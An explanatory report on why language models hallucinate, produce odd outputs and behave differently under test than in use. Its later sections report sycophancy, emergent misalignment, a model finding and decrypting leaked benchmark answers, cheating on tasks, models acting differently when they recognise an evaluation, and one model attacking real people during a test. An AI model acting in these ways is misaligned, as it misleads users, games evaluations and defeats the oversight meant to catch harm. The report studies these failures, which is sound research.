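*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, only continues patterns in text, has no access to facts, and must always produce some output. According to the paper, only an outside system that checks statements against a structured store of facts can eliminate hallucinations. But "I don't know" is also an output, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The paper's more serious objection is that better incentives can't make a model abstain at the right times, because its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than truth.

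That objection is partly right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collected earlier measurements of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, and guessing would give 0.5, so the probabilities do carry information about truth. A later section also describes an internal signal that marks familiar names. But the separation between right and wrong answers is far from perfect and, as with image classifiers, good calibration does not improve it.

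Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing its errors to 5% by abstaining would discard 52% of its right answers, or 390 of the 750 it gets right out of 1,000 questions. With an AUC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. The measurements come from older models such as GPT-4, so newer ones may do better. Still, the simulation suggests that developers also allow guessing because abstention strict enough to prevent most errors would make a model much less useful.

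### How current models score

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It tests recall in fields such as law, health and software, without search or other tools, and its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The net score is that percentage minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions.

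When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, which gave it a net score of about −10.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led it with the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%.

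Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but a model does not need much knowledge to achieve a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was close behind at 8%. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and its net score of 0 would have ranked fourth at the 2025 launch.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented cautious model, and adds the score each would get if a wrong answer cost 9 points.

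| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | −29 |
| Invented cautious model | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% | 48 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly better if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the cautious model is better, unless Fable 5.2 abstains more when its instructions state the higher penalty. A hospital or an airline would therefore need to choose its own penalty for wrong answers before drawing conclusions from the published ranking.

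### What reduces the errors

The simplest remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's input. Many studies have found that this reduces hallucinations. It helps most with rare facts, which training covers worst. But ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found that models given sufficient facts in graphs or tables sometimes relied on what they had learned in training instead. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs a usable estimate of its own uncertainty to determine when to search and how much weight to give the results.

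Another remedy is to ask the model the same question twice. In the *Nature* experiments, each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. The program returned the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
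| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave. It cannot catch a falsehood that the model repeats, so between 9% and 20% of the answers were still wrong. It also triples the number of times the model must run.

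Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, the check improved every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. It also helped slightly under an open rubric with no penalty, but for that test the researchers changed the procedure to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

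A separate program can also apply the threshold, instead of relying on the model to follow it. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was correct, rescaled the estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never increases the number of questions the system answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method scored better than instructing the model to answer or write "I abstain". But when Moon set the scale on one collection of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 75%. Temperatures for image classifiers had the same weakness.

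Yona and colleagues would rather models express doubt than withhold many right answers. If a model is well calibrated and 60% confident in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them loses 60 right answers. Giving all 100 with a warning keeps those 60 and marks the 40 errors as doubtful. The warning has to track the model's confidence in each answer, since a warning on everything carries no information, and it has to reach someone who can check the answer. Warnings don't help with falsehoods the model is highly confident in, which Yona and colleagues expect only more knowledge to fix.

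## Where do a language model's strange outputs come from?

Hallucinations mislead people because they look plausible. Other outputs are obviously odd. A model may miscount the letters in a short word, insert a gambling advertisement into computer code, or praise dictators after extra training only on code. Researchers have traced many of these outputs to particular stages of building a model, beginning with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

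### Letters the model never receives

In 2024, GPT-4 still made mistakes when counting the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) shows that the tokenizer of its successor GPT-4o splits the word into "str", "raw" and "berry". The model receives these pieces as three numbers, which don't encode spelling, so it can learn that "berry" contains two r's only from training text that spells words out.

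Researchers disagreed about how much tokenization explains models' errors in counting letters. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that a model of GPT-4's size has enough layers to count to ten, so its failures on short words must come from not having learned which letters each token contains. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) attributes the errors to the counting itself, because they clustered on letters that occur more than once in a word and did not depend on how frequent the word or token was. But the clustering fits both explanations, because a model that has not learned that "berry" has two r's will also fail mainly on repeated letters.

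By November 2025, the leading models could correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small variations on the question still caused errors. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would correct that answer without fixing the underlying weakness.

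### Tokens with almost no training

Most tokenizers start from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merge neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text. A username that appears many times in one part of the sample can therefore become a token but rarely appear in the model's training text.

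Each token has its own list of weights, which the model uses as input whenever that token appears. Training adjusts this list only when the token occurs, so the username's list stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero. When somebody types the username, the later layers receive numbers unlike any they received in training.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such tokens in published models. They picked the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious weights and gave each model prompts in which repeating the token should have been easy. They counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Typically 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary failed this test. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 such tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX had only 10, probably in part because its developers built the tokenizer from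 the same text that trained the model. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, either writing something else and then failing to distinguish it from the original, or repeating themselves.

GPT-4o's new tokenizer removed the old problem tokens but added others, including phrases from Chinese advertisements. Such advertisements began to appear in OpenAI models' output in 2026. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that in late January developers saw GPT-5.3 mix gambling advertisements into messages and code during long sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem and said they expected a later model to fix it. By mid-August the advertisements were appearing in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations.

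爱范儿 suspects that advertisement tokens in the vocabulary are one cause of strange outputs, which is plausible but incomplete. According to Land and Bartolo, training lowers the logits of tokens that are never the right answer. This explains why a model can't repeat such a token, but not why it would produce one unprompted.

### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. These stated invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in both orders.

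| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text gave the name before the description, asking a question with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. More data, more wordings and larger models did not help. But models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the fault lies in what they learn from training text.

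The training objective may explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss falls if the model predicts "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". Nothing in the sentence trains it to predict "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". When Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. The real gap is wider, because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction.

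Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, scored 0%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data and raised a small model's success at reversal from near zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, conclude that a model can reverse a fact only if training also makes it predict the thing named first, as the sentences about Alice do. They also found signs that models that learn to reverse facts this way store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact.

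Newer models show a much smaller gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it could complete in their original context. When it could write out its reasoning first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues argue that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it.

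However, multiple-choice results are weak evidence for that. If "Tom Cruise" is among the options, a model can check whether Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, using only the direction it learned. Many Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere in both orders, so the small gap may reflect the training text more than any change in how models learn.

### Rewards with side effects

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

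In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training on the main signal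 alone would favour the frank answer. If user ratings make up 30% of the score, the frank answer gets 0.71 and the flattering one 0.76, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the update did well on its other tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives an update to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update liked it. But the reactions that OpenAI measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, which training had rewarded, so the test missed sycophancy for the same reason that a held-out test misses a shortcut it shares with the training data. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

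OpenAI took months to trace another habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. When OpenAI compared training responses to the same problems, it found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for nerdy style tended to favour responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over those without.

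The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, which suggests that the pattern spread through the reuse of model-written text. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5's training had already begun, so OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

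### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that their model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

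In the control experiments that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The teaching version used almost the same code as the version that caused the effect, so the difference seemed to lie in the intent that the examples implied.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect examples, the effect appeared with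 25% incorrect for health, but only with 75% incorrect for code.

The team then used a second network to separate GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. The most influential feature, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

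Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns features for many kinds of character in its first phase of training. Strengthening a villain feature makes all the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which lowers the loss, but it also affects answers on every other subject. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

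Nadaf tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, by removing a group of persona directions from its activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the procedure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it does not show that the broad effect can be removed separately. The teaching control failed in this model too, where fine-tuning on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the teaching version gave 4.5–8.0%.

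Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast recovery but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the training responses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it still gave them on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled a coding task, a failure that the standard test alone would not have revealed.

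*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering eight open models and 13 sets of fine-tuning data. It uses 3,202 test items, while earlier studies often used fewer than 50. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning alone or the test questions caused the misalignment seen in the other models. But models with similar overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in different ways, and the measured rate depends on the questions and on the model that grades the answers.

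### When the causes came to light

In most of these cases, people found the cause only after the model was released. Land and Bartolo examined models already public, and OpenAI investigated the flattery and the goblins after the models were in use. To study the reversal curse and emergent misalignment, researchers had to retrain models under controlled conditions, because outsiders do not know exactly what a commercial model's training text contains.

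Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that describes activations in words, and found references to Russian in the descriptions well before the model wrote any. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

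OpenAI's persona feature could also give an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the test. However, developers facing a new fault would not already know which feature to watch, as the researchers did.

ChatGPT users were still finding advertisements in their conversation titles in October 2026, and fine-tuning on bad examples still caused broad misalignment in open models that November. The evidence on miscounted letters and reversed facts comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

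## What does a good test score say about behaviour in use?

The more examples a held-out test contains, the more precisely it measures a network's accuracy on data from the same source. A larger test does not correct for differences between the test and use. The data may change, the test questions may have appeared in the training data, or a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

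### What can change between test and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the right answer y for each input x stays the same. For example, a hospital causes this kind of shift when it buys a sharper X-ray machine. The network can still fail on the new images, because training fitted the boundaries between its answers only where there were examples.

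In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, but the patients with each diagnosis look the same as before. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If half the patients in the test have pneumonia, 90% of its alarms are right. In a clinic where only 1% have it, 10 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the network raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but only about 8% of its alarms are right.

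In concept shift, the relation P(y|x) between input and answer changes. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, some X-rays need a different label even though the images are the same. Similarly, the correct answer to a question put to a language model, such as "Who is the prime minister?", can change after an election.

Label shift is the easiest of these to correct. An engineer who knows each answer's new frequency can multiply its probability by that frequency, divide by the old one, and rescale the results to sum to 100%. In the example, a 90% probability of pneumonia becomes 8%. Covariate shift is often visible in new images before anyone has labelled them, but detecting a pure concept shift requires new labels. Real changes usually mix the three, and they do the most damage to a network that relies on a shortcut.

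### Rebuilding a famous test

Even a careful attempt to avoid any shift can fail. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the original ImageNet photographs and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. A wide range of existing networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

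Scores on the old tests were too high, but the progress they showed was real. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. This suggests that the gains didn't come from years of tuning networks to the old test images, which should have made them shrink or vanish on the new test.

The new images were probably harder. Paid workers had picked the candidate photographs that showed a named category, and the researchers had tried to choose new images that workers picked about as often as the original ones. When the researchers instead used only photographs that nearly every worker had picked, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Changing how the photographs were selected therefore moved the average score by about 14 points, even though the task was essentially the same.

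In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the fall to chance in the workers' votes. Only a few workers judged each photograph, so some unclear ones got high counts by luck, and the new pool of candidates contained more unclear photographs to begin with. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. That makes the networks look better, but it also means that a team trying to reproduce a test's difficulty missed by several points. Images from a hospital or a road are not selected to match the test, so their difficulty could differ by more.

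### When old and new scores move together

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in many other settings, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. On a graph of accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data, with one point for each network, the points lie close to a line once the axes are suitably stretched. An engineer choosing between two networks can therefore often pick the one with the better score on familiar data. But the engineer can predict how accurate it will be after the shift only if somebody has already tested other networks on labelled data from the new setting.

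The link between ordinary test scores and scores on new data was weaker for some kinds of artificial noise and for tumour tissue from different hospitals. In these cases, networks with similar ordinary scores could differ widely on the new data. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same with copies of one network that differed only in their random seeds. Medicine is therefore one of the fields where this link is least dependable.

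In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) looked for signs of trouble inside the network by recording which connections contribute most for each category and measuring how much the categories differ. This separation was 66% lower for ResNet-50 and 83% lower for InceptionV3 on paintings, cartoons and other stylised versions of ImageNet's subjects than on ordinary photographs. The measure might flag a shift in the data, but both networks are older, and the measure is a stand-in for robustness that does not show how many errors to expect.

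### An eye-screening network in Thai clinics

Google developed a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, about as accurately as specialists do. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken properly, so some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade.

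Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but the clinic then told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening. These problems could not show up in the laboratory score, because it measured accuracy on images good enough to grade.

Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) reported a later trial of the network in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases at nine Thai sites, compared with 85% for specialists who read the images. The shift in the earlier study had mainly reduced the share of patients who got an answer, rather than the accuracy of the answers.

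### What users ask next

Language models face distribution shift whenever people start to use them for new things. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured its effect on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in early 2026. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, cut each off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The team compared the rates with those in GPT-5.4's later conversations with the public.

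The forecasts could be wrong because the later conversations were different, or because the replay did not reproduce parts of the real product, such as its tools. The team separated the two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations. With a perfect replay, the change in conversations alone would still have caused errors, and the worst forecast of a misbehaviour's rate could have been too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came from flaws in the replay.

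### When the test leaks into training

A test score can also be misleading because of leakage, where test items or near copies of them are in the training data, so a network can score well by remembering them. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates or near duplicates in the training sets. If a network gets all of that 10% right and 80% of the rest, it scores 82%, which is 2 points higher than its accuracy on images it hasn't seen.

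The risk of training on test questions is greater for language models, because developers gather their training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Developers can search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can rarely do it, because most companies keep their training text private. Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove copies of the test.

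Outsiders can instead look for signs in the model's behaviour that it trained on the test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. For such a model, the chance that the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it works only if the training text contained the questions in their published order.

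A third way is to compare scores on the suspect test with scores on similar material that is less likely to have leaked. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models must repair real faults in open-source software. Models were given the written description of a fault, but not the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but only 53% on faults from projects outside the benchmark. Models can guess some file names from the description, which helps to explain the 53%. The extra 23 points suggest memory, though file names in the benchmark's projects may also be easier to guess.

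A model with web access can find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this for BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts online. Answers had spread to the public web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some cases Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Removing copies of the test from the training data would not have prevented that.

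### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most in tests of how a model behaves. Developers put the model in a staged situation, such as one where it could delete important files, and use its behaviour there to predict what it would do in real work. This prediction is sound only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

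Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the cases it takes to be tests and in 10% of other cases. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the test gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If it mistakes only 1% of real cases for tests, the rate in use is 9.9%. Running the test a million times would make the 3.6% more precise but no closer to 9.9%. If the model fails at the same rate whether or not it recognises the test, recognition doesn't bias the result.

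Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this misses suspicions it doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) also measures these, using the tool that helped trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to their cause. The rates below are the share of cases in which the tool's descriptions of a Claude model's activations showed signs of evaluation awareness.

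| Setting | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The tool used to detect unwritten suspicions sometimes invents details, and nobody can check its output by observing a model's beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measured rate of suspicion changed as expected, and found that it fell when they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic. The evidence for a difference between tests and real use is stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

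Models have come to recognise tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same reinforcement learning run. Some rates were far higher by the end of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that December. According to a report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one of the pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it. But it rules out the simple remedy of counting only the runs without any suspicion, because only 40 of every 1,000 would be left, and they might be unusual in other ways.

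### Does recognition change behaviour?

Knowing that a model often recognises tests is not enough to tell how far its score is off, or in which direction. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently afterwards, which would make its score too good. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use.

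Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its true objective moved the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling them a false objective moved it in the other. The gap between test and use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. For example, a model that infers that a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning that it would act on in real work.

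A small experiment with a newer model also fits the finding that the objective matters, though at first it seems to disagree. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The result fits the finding because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier experiment.

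Developers seldom publish how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, which readers need to know to correct the score.

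Models also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real.

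### What more realistic tests can repair

Williams and colleagues tested models by replaying real conversations, which removes most of the clues that mark a test. The models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The method also reduces distribution shift, because the inputs come from recent users.

The replay also made better forecasts. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate in use changed by at least half, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right. The rates themselves were harder to forecast. Overall, the replay did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating that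 the team calls calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Outside researchers can use public collections of chats instead of private ones, though this makes the forecasts weaker. Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay, because a file or web page may have changed since the original conversation, and a crude imitation of it could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

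Ordinary conversations also contain few emergencies. The team aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies, but a high-stakes application may need assurance about much rarer events. Developers still have to stage these rare situations, and a staged emergency is easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary request. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests and simulated deployment with monitoring of models in use and deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

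## How many tests would it take to trust a network?

The number of trials limits what a test can establish, even when no questions have leaked and the test conditions match those of actual use. As failures get rarer, the number of trials needed to test for them quickly becomes impractical.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails with probability p each time it runs, independently of every other time. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

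(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a network with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

Showing that a network fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes 3 million trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

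A network that only just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a network must fail only about once in 28 million trials, so it has to be much more reliable than the test can show.

The table gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a network's failure rate is below one in a million. Each failure during testing raises that number.

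| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

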